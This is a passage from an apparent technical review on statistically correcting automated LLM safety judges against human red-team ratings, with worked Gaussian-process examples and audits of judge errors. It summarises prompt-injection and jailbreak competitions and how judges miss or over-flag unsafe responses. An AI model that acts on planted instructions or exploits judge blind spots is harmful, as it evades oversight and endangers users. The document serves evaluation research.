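Extra judges can't replace human raters. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits each score into the tested model's average, the scenario's difficulty, the judge's offset and leftover noise. It measures each judge's offset from the average of all the judges, so any error they all share becomes part of the tested model's score.

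Several judges are also hard to order by accuracy, as the 2000 model's chain requires, because one may be better with ciphers and another with Chinese. *A graphical multi-fidelity Gaussian process model* (2021) replaces the chain with a network of dependencies, which gave much better predictions in a test with five simulators that had no natural ranking.

### Yes-or-no labels and log-odds

Suppose people label $n(x)$ responses under conditions $x$ and call $y(x)$ of them unsafe. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an unsafe verdict from a person and $q(x)$ is the judge's unsafe rate, the model becomes

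$$y(x) \sim \text{Binomial}\bigl(n(x), p(x)\bigr), \qquad \log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = \rho \log\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} + \delta(x).$$

The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50%, about −0.85 at 30% and about −2.94 at 5%. Log-odds can take any value, which suits a Gaussian process, while the probability stays between 0 and 1. With $\rho = 1$, a discrepancy of −0.80 lowers a judge's rate of 30% to 16%, and a rate of 3% to 1.4%. Subtracting 14 percentage points from both rates would make the second one negative.

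The binomial distribution also gives each count the right weight. With 100 labels, the observed rate has a standard error of five points if the true rate is 50%, but only one point if it is 1%. Normal noise with a constant variance would treat the two as equally precise. Counts of zero are another problem for a normal model on the log-odds scale. If none of 20 responses is unsafe, the observed log-odds is minus infinity, but the binomial likelihood is $(1-p)^{20}$. This likelihood favours low rates but does not rule out 10%, at which all 20 responses would be safe 12% of the time.

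This makes computation harder, because the posterior no longer has an exact formula. For this reason, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) kept normal noise for their yes-or-no data in *ProEval*. They also tried a version designed for such data, with an approximate posterior, but it often did worse. On a test of implicit reasoning, its estimate of a model's failure rate was off by 17 percentage points. However, they were estimating averages over whole benchmarks, where errors on individual prompts can cancel out. Such cancellation is less help to someone who wants to know whether the failure rate in one category is 1% or 3%.

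A more basic objection is that log-odds can make a simple error look complicated. If a judge has 90% sensitivity and specificity everywhere, and $\rho = 1$, the discrepancy is zero where 50% of responses are truly unsafe, because the judge also flags 50%. Where 10% are unsafe, it flags 18%, and the discrepancy is −0.68. Where 1% are unsafe, it flags 10.8%, and the discrepancy is −2.5. On the percentage scale, a straight line with constant $\rho$ and $\delta$ would describe the judge's error exactly.

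The analyst must also decide what counts as one trial, because attack success rates usually count goals, not attempts, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 40% of the time. Comparing a judge's rate per goal with a human rate per attempt would produce a discrepancy of about −2.5, even if the judge and the raters agreed about every response.

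### Responses, categories and whole models

The model can be fitted to single responses, to categories or to whole tested systems.

Using single responses as the unit of analysis gives the most data points. The MLCommons team's human check has 859 responses, but they come from only 15 prompts, so they are far from independent. At this level, $\delta$ can depend on features of the response, such as its length or whether it is in cipher. But each label carries little information, and the judge must give a probability, because the log-odds of a plain yes or no is infinite. An analyst can get a probability by running the judge many times, or by reading the probabilities that the underlying language model assigns to each verdict.

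*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) includes 185 human-labelled responses: 75 in English, 55 in Chinese and 55 in a mixture of the two. The judge and the annotator agreed closely on unsafe compliance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the paper concludes that the judge is equally reliable across these forms. But with 55 labels, changing just one moves the estimated error by nearly two percentage points, so modest differences between languages could easily go unnoticed. The sample also contains a deliberately high share of unsafe responses, so an analyst would have to reweight it before estimating a discrepancy for ordinary test traffic.

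Fitting to categories replaces individual labels with less noisy counts, but the number of categories grows quickly. The eleven hazards, eleven analysed attacks and eight systems of the MLCommons benchmark make 968 combinations, so its 859 human labels average less than one per combination. One remedy is to write $\delta$ as the sum of a hazard effect, an attack effect and a system effect. This leaves 30 effects to estimate instead of 968, but it requires assuming that a given attack affects the judge's error equally in every hazard.

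Partial pooling also helps by pulling the estimate for each category towards the common average, most strongly where there are few data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) analysed people's successes and failures on five tasks with and without pooling across tasks, and cross-validation favoured a pooled version. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* used a mixed model, the standard tool for partial pooling, on its attack results, but a classifier supplied the labels, so the analysis describes the proxy and contains no human data from which to estimate $\delta$.

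Comparing whole systems provides the least data. The MLCommons benchmark would supply eight points. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, compares human and automated ratings over 20 combinations of model and task type and finds a correlation of $r = 0.962$. Even with this correlation, the typical error remaining after the best straight-line correction would be 27% of the spread in the human scores. The correlation would also be the same if the judge scored every system far too harshly. From 20 points, the analyst would have to estimate $\rho$ and the discrepancy's mean, variance and lengthscales. Yet when the proxy is an automated attacker, the analyst can compare only totals by category or by system.

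### Distance between prompts and categories

A Gaussian process requires the analyst to specify how strongly the discrepancy under one set of conditions correlates with the discrepancy under another. If the conditions are heights, the correlation can depend on the distance between them in metres, but harm categories such as fraud and self-harm have no such distance, so the analyst has to define one.

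The simplest choice is the Hamming distance, the number of features on which two sets of conditions differ. A role-play attack about fraud in English is at distance 1 from the same attack in Chinese, and at distance 2 from a Chinese role-play attack about weapons. If the correlation is $\exp(-h/2)$ at distance $h$, it is 0.61 for one difference and 0.37 for two. The drawback is that all hazards are equally far apart, so labels on fraud would help estimate the correction for scams no more than the correction for self-harm.

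A finer distance between prompts can be computed from their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) puts a Gaussian process on the log-odds that a language model will solve a training problem. The correlation between problems with embeddings $x$ and $x'$ is $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2h^2)$, where $h$ is a lengthscale.

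For a discrepancy, however, two prompts should count as close if the judge makes similar errors on them, whether or not they share a topic. A judge may handle a request about explosives well in plain English but not in cipher. Its errors may be more similar on two ciphered requests about unrelated topics.

Huang and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which items are similar. One used embeddings, and the other used records of which items other language models had tended to get wrong together. On their four safety datasets, a language model rated content and they counted its disagreements with human safety labels, so the function they estimated described where the judge goes wrong. They then estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's disagreement rate after checking 1% of the items. On ToxicChat, a set of chatbot conversations, the estimate was off by 12.5 percentage points with raw embeddings, 0.2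 with the other models' records, and an average of 6.4 with plain random sampling. Raw embeddings did worse than random sampling on three of the four datasets.

These results come from one model and very small samples, but they suggest that records of earlier judges' errors are a better guide to similarity than the wording of prompts. The estimates don't distinguish false alarms from missed failures, so they show where a judge is unreliable but not in which direction to correct it.

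### A worked example with three categories

Suppose a judge has scored so many responses in hazard categories A, B and C that its unsafe rate, 30% in each, is effectively known. The log-odds of that rate are $\log(0.3/0.7) = -0.847$. Suppose also that $\rho = 1$ and that $\delta$ has prior mean 0 and variance 0.25 in every category. The prior correlation of $\delta$ in A with $\delta$ in B is 0.6, and with $\delta$ in C it is 0.

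People label responses only in A. Suppose they call 12 of 74 unsafe, or 16%. The log-odds is $\log(12/62) = -1.64$, which is 0.80 below the judge's. Under a standard approximation, the variance of this difference is $1/12 + 1/62 \approx 0.10$. If we treat the observed log-odds as normal with that variance, instead of using the exact binomial likelihood, we can do the remaining calculations by hand.

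The observed difference varies for two reasons, the unknown discrepancy and the noise in the labels, so its total variance is $0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35$. If $c$ is the prior covariance between $\delta$ in A and $\delta$ in the category of interest, the Gaussian process formulas reduce to

$$\text{mean of } \delta = \frac{c}{0.35}\times(-0.80), \qquad \text{variance of } \delta = 0.25 - \frac{c^2}{0.35}.$$

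For A itself, $c$ is the full prior variance, 0.25. The mean is $0.714 \times (-0.80) = -0.571$, and the variance falls to 0.071. Adding the mean to the judge's log-odds gives $-0.847 - 0.571 = -1.418$, and $1/(1+e^{1.418})$ is about 20%. This is higher than the 16% the raters found because the prior moves the estimate part of the way back towards the judge's. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations, or $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.071} = 0.52$, either side of $-1.418$, which converts to a range of 13% to 29%.

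For B, $c = 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$. The mean is $0.429 \times (-0.80) = -0.343$ and the variance is $0.25 - 0.15^2/0.35 = 0.186$. The corrected log-odds is −1.190, which corresponds to a probability of 23%. For C, $c = 0$, so the mean stays at 0 and the variance at 0.25.

| Category | Covariance with A | Mean of $\delta$ | Variance of $\delta$ | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
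| A | 0.25 | −0.571 | 0.071 | 20% | 13 to 29% |
| B | 0.15 | −0.343 | 0.186 | 23% | 12 to 41% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 30% | 14 to 53% |

C gets no correction, so its estimate stays at the judge's 30%, and its interval comes entirely from the prior variance. If the analyst had chosen a variance of 1 instead of 0.25 with the same data, the interval would run from 6% to 75%.

The correction in B also depends on the assumed correlation of 0.6. The corrected rate would be 27% with a correlation of 0.3 and 20% with a correlation of 0.9. Labels in A alone provide no evidence about which correlation is right, and even an unlimited number of them would only reduce B's variance from 0.186 to 0.16. New human labels would be most useful in C, where another 74 of similar quality would cut the variance from 0.25 to 0.071. In A, they would cut it from 0.071 to 0.042.

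Han, Lee and Lee (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, illustrate the same problem with a metal part under load. The low-fidelity model leaves out permanent bending, so its error keeps growing once the load is high enough. The accurate runs were all at lower loads, so the fitted discrepancy falls back to its mean at high loads.

They address this with expert knowledge about where the low-fidelity model goes wrong. A language model reads an expert's description of the missing physics and picks which of two designs needs the larger upward correction. A Gaussian process turns about 24 of these comparisons into a curve, and the accurate data determine the curve's size and sign. For category C, the equivalent knowledge might be that many prompts are in a cipher the judge can't decode. But the direction of the error has to come from the expert or from labels, because a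 judge that can't decode a response might classify it as either safe or unsafe.

### The nearest published uses

No published study appears to fit the full Kennedy–O'Hagan model to human red-team results. The closest work on judges is by Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, who fitted a simpler model of their own, without a Gaussian process, to ratings of general answer quality. They write a judge's score on the log-odds scale as $\beta$ times the human score plus $\gamma^\top X$, where $X$ lists features of the response such as length and tone. Rearranged, this is

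$$Z_{\text{human}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,Z_{\text{judge}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\gamma^\top X,$$

so $1/\beta$ plays the part of $\rho$, and the second term is a discrepancy that depends linearly on the features.

With between 20 and 320 human labels, the corrected scores predicted human ratings better than the raw ones did, averaged across six judges. Most of the gain came from rescaling the score and moving the cut-offs between ratings, which needs no features. The features were more useful for diagnosis, such as finding that all six judges marked longer answers down relative to people. Far from the labelled data, a linear discrepancy keeps growing instead of returning to its mean as a Gaussian process does, and it may be wrong there too.

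To choose laboratory experiments, *LABO* estimates $\rho$ by least squares from the points that have both a language model's prediction and a measurement, then fits a Gaussian process to the residuals. On the flow-battery task, where $r = 0.806$, a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for about 65% of the variation in the measurements. On a task of designing porous materials to separate two gases, LABO needed 8 accurate evaluations to match an ordinary search that used 60. Replacing the language model's predictions with random numbers made the search slower and its final result worse, so the predictions were informative.

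LABO runs a new experiment when the discrepancy accounts for more than 75% of the remaining variance. That rule wouldn't transfer well to safety testing, because when a judge's rate is known almost exactly, the discrepancy accounts for nearly all the variance everywhere. In the worked example, its share is 100% in both A and C, although A already has 74 human labels. The size of the remaining variance is a better guide than the discrepancy's share of it.

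*Beyond Static Bias* (2026) uses a simpler setup, choosing between a weak judge's feedback and correct reference labels while searching for the best of four prompting policies. It limits how far the two sources can differ, with a limit that shrinks as the judge gets more queries. This is enough to decide which source to consult next, but it doesn't correct the judge's scores.

Nasr, Elham and Sheikh (2026), in *MAST*, relax the assumption that the discrepancy $\delta$ is independent of the low-fidelity model's output. They let $\delta$ depend on $x$ and on that model's predicted value and variance at $x$. This would suit the judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, because its error in log-odds changes with the rate it reports.

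Tests on engineering problems and standard test functions compared MAST's error with that of a model built using the whole budget for accurate runs. On a model of water flow through a borehole, the ratio of error to the accurate-only model's error was 0.88 for MAST and 3.47 for the constant-$\rho$ Kennedy–O'Hagan model. On two test functions where the discrepancy had the same form everywhere, the constant-$\rho$ model did better, with ratios of 0.29 and 0.35 against MAST's 0.69 and 0.64.

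The test most like a safety evaluation used a dataset of crystalline materials whose inputs are categories compared by Hamming distance. None of the nine methods that combined cheap and accurate data had a lower error than the accurate-only model. MAST came closest, with 1.06 times that model's error, while the constant-$\rho$ model had 2.37 times. The cheapest source in these benchmarks generally cost a tenth as much as the accurate one, so using it meant giving up a noticeable number of accurate runs. A judge costs so little compared with a human rater that testers would give up almost no human labels to use one, but they could still get a worse estimate if they fitted the discrepancy badly.

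## How automated judges differ from human safety ratings

To choose a suitable form for the discrepancy, testers need to know which way judges err, by how much, and what the error depends on. The most direct evidence comes from paired labels, in which people and a judge score the same responses.

### From a confusion matrix to a discrepancy

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for language models that take spoken input. The judge was a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to tell refusals from unsafe compliance. To check it, annotators labelled 500 responses without knowing which model had produced them, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided. The responses came from five models, with and without the defence, and some were responses to automated attacks.

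| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| Total | 274 | 226 | 500 |

Human annotators rated 186 of the 500 responses unsafe (37.2%), while the judge flagged 226 (45.2%). The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses that annotators rated unsafe, a sensitivity of 98.4%, and cleared 271 of the 314 they rated safe, a specificity of 86.3%. It agreed with the annotators on 90.8% of all responses.

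The gap of eight percentage points equals (43 − 3)/500, because a false alarm and a missed failure cancel when only the totals matter. Its standard error is about 1.3 points, so chance can't explain it. On the log-odds scale with $\rho = 1$,

$$\delta = \log\frac{186}{314} - \log\frac{226}{274} = -0.52 + 0.19 = -0.33.$$

The value −0.33 does not hold for every system. Even if the judge's error rates were constant, $\delta$ would depend on the true unsafe rate, and it would be −1.42 for a system with 5% of responses unsafe. The judge's specificity cannot be constant either. If it were always 86.3%, the judge would flag at least 13.7% of any large set of responses. But with the defence on, it flagged only 0.58% of one model's answers to 520 spoken requests, so it must have classified nearly all the safe answers correctly.

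In all 43 false alarms, the model clearly refused and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous or how to prevent the harm. This suggests that the judge's specificity depends on how often a model adds such material to its refusals.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the judge overstates their attack success rates and understates the benefit of their defence. This would follow if the judge's error rates were the same with and without the defence, because the measured reduction in attack success would be the true reduction times 0.847 (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). But a defence that works by inducing refusals may also change how often refusals come with extra material, and so change the error rates. Checking the claim would take separate confusion matrices for the defended and undefended models.

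### Which way judges err

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges on 596 responses from the validation set of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Three annotators had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose language models given a short instruction to decide whether the response complied with the harmful request.

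The classifier had a precision of 0.835, meaning that people agreed with 83.5% of its unsafe verdicts, and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.974, meaning that it flagged 97.4% of the responses people called unsafe. The general models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall was 0.06, 0.17 and 0.65. Gao's figures imply that people called about 270 of the responses unsafe, which is enough to calculate how often each judge called a response unsafe.

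Timm and colleagues combined three automated evaluators to score their leaderboard and checked the combined evaluator against human labels on 600 responses. It agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of the responses, wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe ones and missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks. These figures imply that people rated about 41% of the responses unsafe, while the evaluator rated about 33% unsafe.

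| Judge | Human labels | Human unsafe rate | Judge unsafe rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned judge for spoken requests | 500 | 37% | 45% | 98% | 86% | −0.33 |
| HarmBench classifier | 596 | 45% | 53% | 97% | 84% | −0.30 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 596 | 45% | 36% | 65% | 87% | +0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 596 | 45% | 8% | 17% | 99% | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 596 | 45% | 3% | 6% | 99% | +3.3 |
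| Combined leaderboard evaluator | 600 | 41% | 33% | 76% | 98% | +0.36 |

A negative $\delta$ means the judge flags too much. The leaderboard evaluator and the judge for spoken requests agree with people to nearly the same degree, but need corrections in opposite directions.

Both classifiers fine-tuned for safety flag too much, and by almost the same amount. Another such classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, also flagged too much in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026). It matched the consensus of two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors were false alarms. With only five errors, though, all would be of the same kind one time in sixteen even if false alarms and misses were equally likely.

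General-purpose models more often miss failures, with exceptions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. The size of the imbalance varied with the prompt. Fanar made about fourteen misses for each false alarm under one prompt, twenty under another, and five when the prompt included worked examples. Its safety filter also blocked it from judging many of the violations, so these counts leave out part of the sample. Gao didn't tune the prompts for the general models, and better wording might have raised their recall.

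### The March 2026 audit

All these judges except the two Qwen models look moderately useful. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used a much larger sample, reports that its judges were on average only slightly better than guessing.

The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and sent them to four open-weight models, both as written and with four automated attacks. The StrongREJECT judge scored every response, and people labelled only the ones it flagged. They collected 6,642 labels, although one passage gives the total as 6,442. The researchers produced 2,370 of the labels, and the rest came from hired labellers who had passed a ten-item quiz. In a manual review of 90 assignments, 95% of the harmful-or-not verdicts agreed.

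The scale ran from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or above counted as harmful. Partial compliance with heavy caveats scored 3, and instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22%. The paper prints the harmful and harmless percentages the wrong way round, but its statement that higher scores were rarer is consistent with the 22% figure. StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about more than three-quarters of the responses it flagged in this sample.

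The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, chosen so that half of those for each pairing of attack and tested model were harmful. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption.

Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and tested model. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. With an average of 137 responses per combination, each figure has a standard error of about four points, so this 13-point difference, picked from many, is only suggestive. In general, responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

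Accuracy also varied between harm categories and between individual requests within them. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised the average to 70%, but choosing those requests after seeing the results exaggerates the gain.

A different threshold would not have helped much. The researchers measured how often a judge scores a harmful response higher than a harmless one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. JailJudge's figure on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Combining judges would not have helped much either, because their errors overlap. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that the other three had all got wrong.

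Some of the poor accuracy comes from how the researchers built the sample. StrongREJECT had flagged every response in it, so StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on the balanced subset, no matter how accurate it is on ordinary output. Other judges that tend to flag the same responses would also score close to 50%.

Suppose a judge correctly labels all 9,000 plain refusals that an attack produces, but only 57% of the 1,000 difficult responses. Its accuracy over all 10,000 is 95.7%. Differences between samples in the share of difficult responses could explain much of the gap between the audit's results and the 94.8% agreement reported for the 8B version of Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges audited.

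The audit also can't determine the sign of $\delta$ for the full set of responses. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had rated safe, so the number of harmful ones among them is unknown.

### Differences by hazard, language and tested system

Several studies report how a single judge's error rates vary with the test conditions. Timm and colleagues' evaluator missed 33% of jailbreaks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity. If its measured success rate were 30% in both areas, and false alarms were negligible, the true rates would be about 45% and 34%. The corresponding values of $\delta$ are +0.64 and +0.18. False alarms were most common for chemical threats, at 7.6%, and below 3% in every other area.

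An automated judge's verdict can depend as much on a response's wording as on its subject. *Know Thy Judge* reports that changing the style of a model's output can raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Deliberate attempts to deceive a judge can raise its error rate even further.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) shows that a stable agreement rate can hide differences in a judge's errors across models. Its judge matched human labels on 86.4% of an existing set of responses and 87.6% of 900 new ones, 100 from each of nine models. For one of the nine, OPT, most of the errors were harmless text flagged as hateful, so its hate rate would need a different correction from the one for the whole set.

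AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, seem to be harder to judge than chatbots. In the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Human annotators and two automated judges marked each run as a pass or a fail. Depending on the language, one judge's marks differed from the human annotators' on 15% to 36% of runs, and the other's on 23% to 41%.

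The automated judges usually disagreed with human raters more often on privacy tasks than on fraud tasks. In English, the better judge disagreed on 12% of fraud runs and 20% of privacy runs, and the other judge on 16% and 34%. The pattern was the same in French and Korean. In Mandarin, the rates were far higher for both judges, at 34% and 45% for fraud and 52% and 65% for privacy. Hindi was a partial exception, because the better judge did about equally well on both risks.

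The fraud and privacy results aren't directly comparable, because only the privacy tasks included ambiguous but harmless requests. People can also disagree about whether, say, sending a patient's details to a doctor without anonymising them is a leak.

The direction of the errors also varied. Both judges were usually more lenient than people, often because people counted it as a failure when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. In Mandarin, both judges were stricter than people. In Farsi, one judge's errors were mostly too lenient on fraud but more often too strict on privacy.

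### Why averages can agree when single verdicts do not

Staff of Japan's AI safety institute compared one judge with their own annotations of the agents' English runs. Their percentages for one agent correspond to these counts:

| Type of task | Runs | Passed by people | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request, with a malicious instruction hidden in the data | 38 | 25 | 10 |
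| Harmless request that needs careful handling | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| All tasks | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The automated judge and the human raters both gave an overall pass rate of 56.4%. But the judge passed 15 more runs than the raters did on malicious requests and 15 fewer on hidden instructions, so it must have disagreed with them on at least 30 runs, or 19%. These errors cancelled in the overall rate, but they would not if the same agent were tested on a different mix of tasks.

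Automated scores can correlate highly with human ratings and still differ from them by a constant offset, as the *UniSAFE* scores do. Three annotators each rated the harmfulness of up to 3,540 outputs from 1 (no harm) to 3 (high risk), with 0 for a refusal. The correlation of 0.962 reported earlier used the average of three judges across 20 combinations of tested model and task type. Individually, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.949 with the human ratings, GPT-5 Nano 0.953 and Qwen2.5-VL 0.961.

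Gemini's correlation was 0.949, but its average was below the human average in all 20 cells, by a mean of 0.11 points for image outputs and 0.38 for text. On average, GPT-5 Nano scored images 0.14 points higher than people did and text 0.12 lower.

The published cell averages are also enough to compare different corrections to Gemini's scores. Without correction, the root-mean-square gap between Gemini and people is 0.28 points. Adding one constant to all of Gemini's scores reduces it to 0.15, and also allowing a scale factor $\rho$ doesn't reduce it further. Using one constant for image outputs and another for text, with no scale factor, reduces it to 0.07. Every correction looks more accurate than it would on new data because it was fitted and tested on the same 20 cells, but using two constants leaves about half the error of using one constant and a scale factor, with no more parameters.

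*UniSAFE* concludes that any one of its three judges could replace the group, which is reasonable for ranking models but wrong for estimating absolute rates. All three judges put the tested models in the same order as people did. But for GPT-5 on text-only tasks, the attack success rate is 2.1% with Gemini as the judge and 12.3% with GPT-5 Nano, even though the two judges' average scores correlate at 0.961.

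Some ways of aggregating verdicts amplify errors. One attack in the March audit makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, and a single flagged response usually counts as a success. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.5% over 100 safe responses and nearly 100% over 10,000. When the researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, this attack fell from most to least successful in one comparison.

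The near-chance accuracy in the audit is compatible with the correlations above 0.94 in *UniSAFE*. The audit scored single verdicts on responses that had already misled one judge or really were harmful. *UniSAFE* averaged scores over many outputs, including easy ones, from models whose safety differed widely. For text-only outputs, for example, human ratings averaged 0.63 for GPT-5 and 1.96 for Qwen. A judge can detect a difference that large even if it makes many mistakes on individual responses.

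### A plausible form for the discrepancy

The best-supported part of $\delta$ is an offset for each judge and prompt. This offset may be about −0.3 for a fine-tuned classifier, but Gao's results put it above +3 for an untested general model. An analyst can't assume its sign, so the prior should be wide until some paired labels are available.

Around that offset, the error changes with the conditions. It is probably easier to model sensitivity and specificity separately than to model $\delta$ directly, because missed failures and false alarms have different causes. A refusal followed by related material can produce a false alarm, while an agent that starts a harmful task and pauses can produce a miss. If $p$ is the human unsafe rate and $s(x)$ and $c(x)$ are the sensitivity and specificity under conditions $x$, the judge's unsafe rate is

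$$q(x) = s(x)\,p(x) + \bigl(1-c(x)\bigr)\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr).$$

The log-odds of $s$ and $c$ can each include effects for hazard, language, attack and response style, and $\delta$ follows from $s$ and $c$. However, estimating $s(x)$ requires labels on truly unsafe responses, and a safe system produces few such responses.

Modeling $\delta$ as a sum of separate effects may not be enough. On the 25 English privacy tasks with hidden instructions, people passed 21 of one agent's runs and the judge passed 7. For the other agent, people passed 1 and the judge passed 5. With failure as the outcome, $\delta$ is −2.6 for the first agent and +1.8 for the second, even though the hazard, language and type of task were the same. The judge also gave the two agents almost the same score, so no correction based only on hazard, language and task type could recover the large difference people found. $\delta$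 therefore has to depend on the tested system too, and on how the system interacts with the type of task.

These values also indicate roughly how wide the prior should be. The worked example with three hazard categories used a prior variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5, which is compatible with the difference between biology and cybersecurity in Timm and colleagues' data. That prior would be much too narrow for the agents. Counts of 25 are noisy, but the agents' value of −2.6 is more than five prior standard deviations from zero.

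Little evidence supports a discrepancy that varies smoothly with the subject of a request. The March audit found large differences between individual requests, and a change of style alone can substantially alter a judge's miss rate. If an analyst uses a Gaussian process, the distance measure should include features of the response, such as whether it opens with a refusal, and the model needs an extra term for variation between individual requests that distance does not explain.

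## What human red teaming measures that automated tests miss

When programs write the attacks, paired labels can reveal a judge's errors, but they contain no information about what human attackers would have achieved.

Let $J$ be the judge's success rate on automated attacks, $H$ the rate that human raters would assign to the same attacks, and $T$ the human-rated success rate of human attackers, which is the target. Then

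$$T - J = (T - H) + (H - J).$$

The first bracket is the difference between the two kinds of attacker, and the second is the judge's error. Suppose $J$ is 20%, $H$ is 15% and $T$ is 45%. The judge's figure is 25 points too low. A team that collects human labels and corrects the judge perfectly will report 15%, which is 30 points too low. The judge's false alarms had partly offset the automated attacker's weakness, and the correction removed only the false alarms. On the log-odds scale with $\rho = 1$, the total discrepancy is about +1.2, with +1.5 from the attackers and −0.3 from the judge.

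A correction learned on automated attacks may also be wrong for human ones. Suppose the same judge counts 30% of the human attacks as successful while raters count 45%, perhaps because people extract harmful help in ways that look innocent. The judge's rate is then 15 points too low on human attacks, although it is 5 points too high on automated ones. Subtracting 5 points from the human-attack rate would lower it to 25% and increase the error to 20 points.

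The difference between attackers, $T - H$, is also much harder to measure than the judge's error. To observe it, testers have to run a human exercise and an automated one against the same system with the same goals, and they get only one difference per goal or category.

### People and programs against the same systems

The few studies that have done this differ on the sign of $T - H$. Most concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for.

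*The Attacker Moves Second* compares an automated search with the participants in an online competition on 29 scenarios, each combining a model, a defence and a malicious goal. With up to 800 queries per scenario, the search succeeded on 69% of them. The participants collectively scored 100%, since at least one person succeeded on every scenario. Only three people tried all 29; the best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. $T - H$ is therefore +31 points if the target is what a crowd can do, +6 points if it is the best of the three individuals, and negative if it is either of the others. According to the paper, hundreds of people may have tried a scenario independently while the search had a single run, and people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

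A newer automated attacker reverses the result. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that this model, which the company trained specifically for red teaming, succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. If those people defined the target, $T - H$ would be −71 points. The scenarios came from a 2025 competition, according to the accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026). The researchers replaced each human-written attack with one written by a model. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, did about as well as people when it wrote a single untested attack. It did much better when it could first try drafts on the defending model, so some of the automated advantage comes from repeated tries.

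Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red may not be better than people at everything, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would not try. Neither comparison could have measured this, since the organisers had fixed the scenarios and goals beforehand. A human red team with an open brief also decides what to attack. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out, much red teaming aims to prove that a failure exists, or to find kinds of failure nobody had thought of, without measuring any rate. When a team finds a new kind of failure, it adds a goal to the list, and no correction to the success rate on the old goals can account for the new one.

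Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, had far more data but less control over it. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of a public website with 30 challenges. For each user-challenge pair, they recorded whether the user ever succeeded and whether any session looked automated. Users succeeded in 69.5% of the pairs with apparent automation and 47.6% of those without.

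This is weak evidence that automation caused the difference. People who can automate an attack are probably better attackers anyway. The researchers also first sorted sessions by number of requests, labelling those with more than 1,000 automated and those with ten or fewer manual, so to some extent they were comparing long attempts with short ones. In 187 of the 347 "automated" combinations, the user had also worked by hand.

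*Render Before Reading* (2026), which evaluates a defence against prompt injection, gives an idea of what expert data cost. Seven specialists spent 144 hours attacking the same systems that the study's automated attackers targeted, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, about 20 an hour, and 386 worked against at least one model, so each successful attack cost roughly $52.

In one part of the study, the researchers pooled human and automated attacks on 45 pairs of task and malicious goal. The specialists had covered only 42 of the pairs, and the researchers counted the other three as human failures. This caps the human success rate at 93%, however good the specialists were. An analyst estimating $T - H$ should treat those three pairs as missing data.

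### Attempt budgets and attacker populations

Much of the disagreement between human and automated results comes from differences in effort and in how researchers count successes. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to break the rules of agents built on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. But participants obtained every targeted behaviour from every model, so the success rate per behaviour was 100%.

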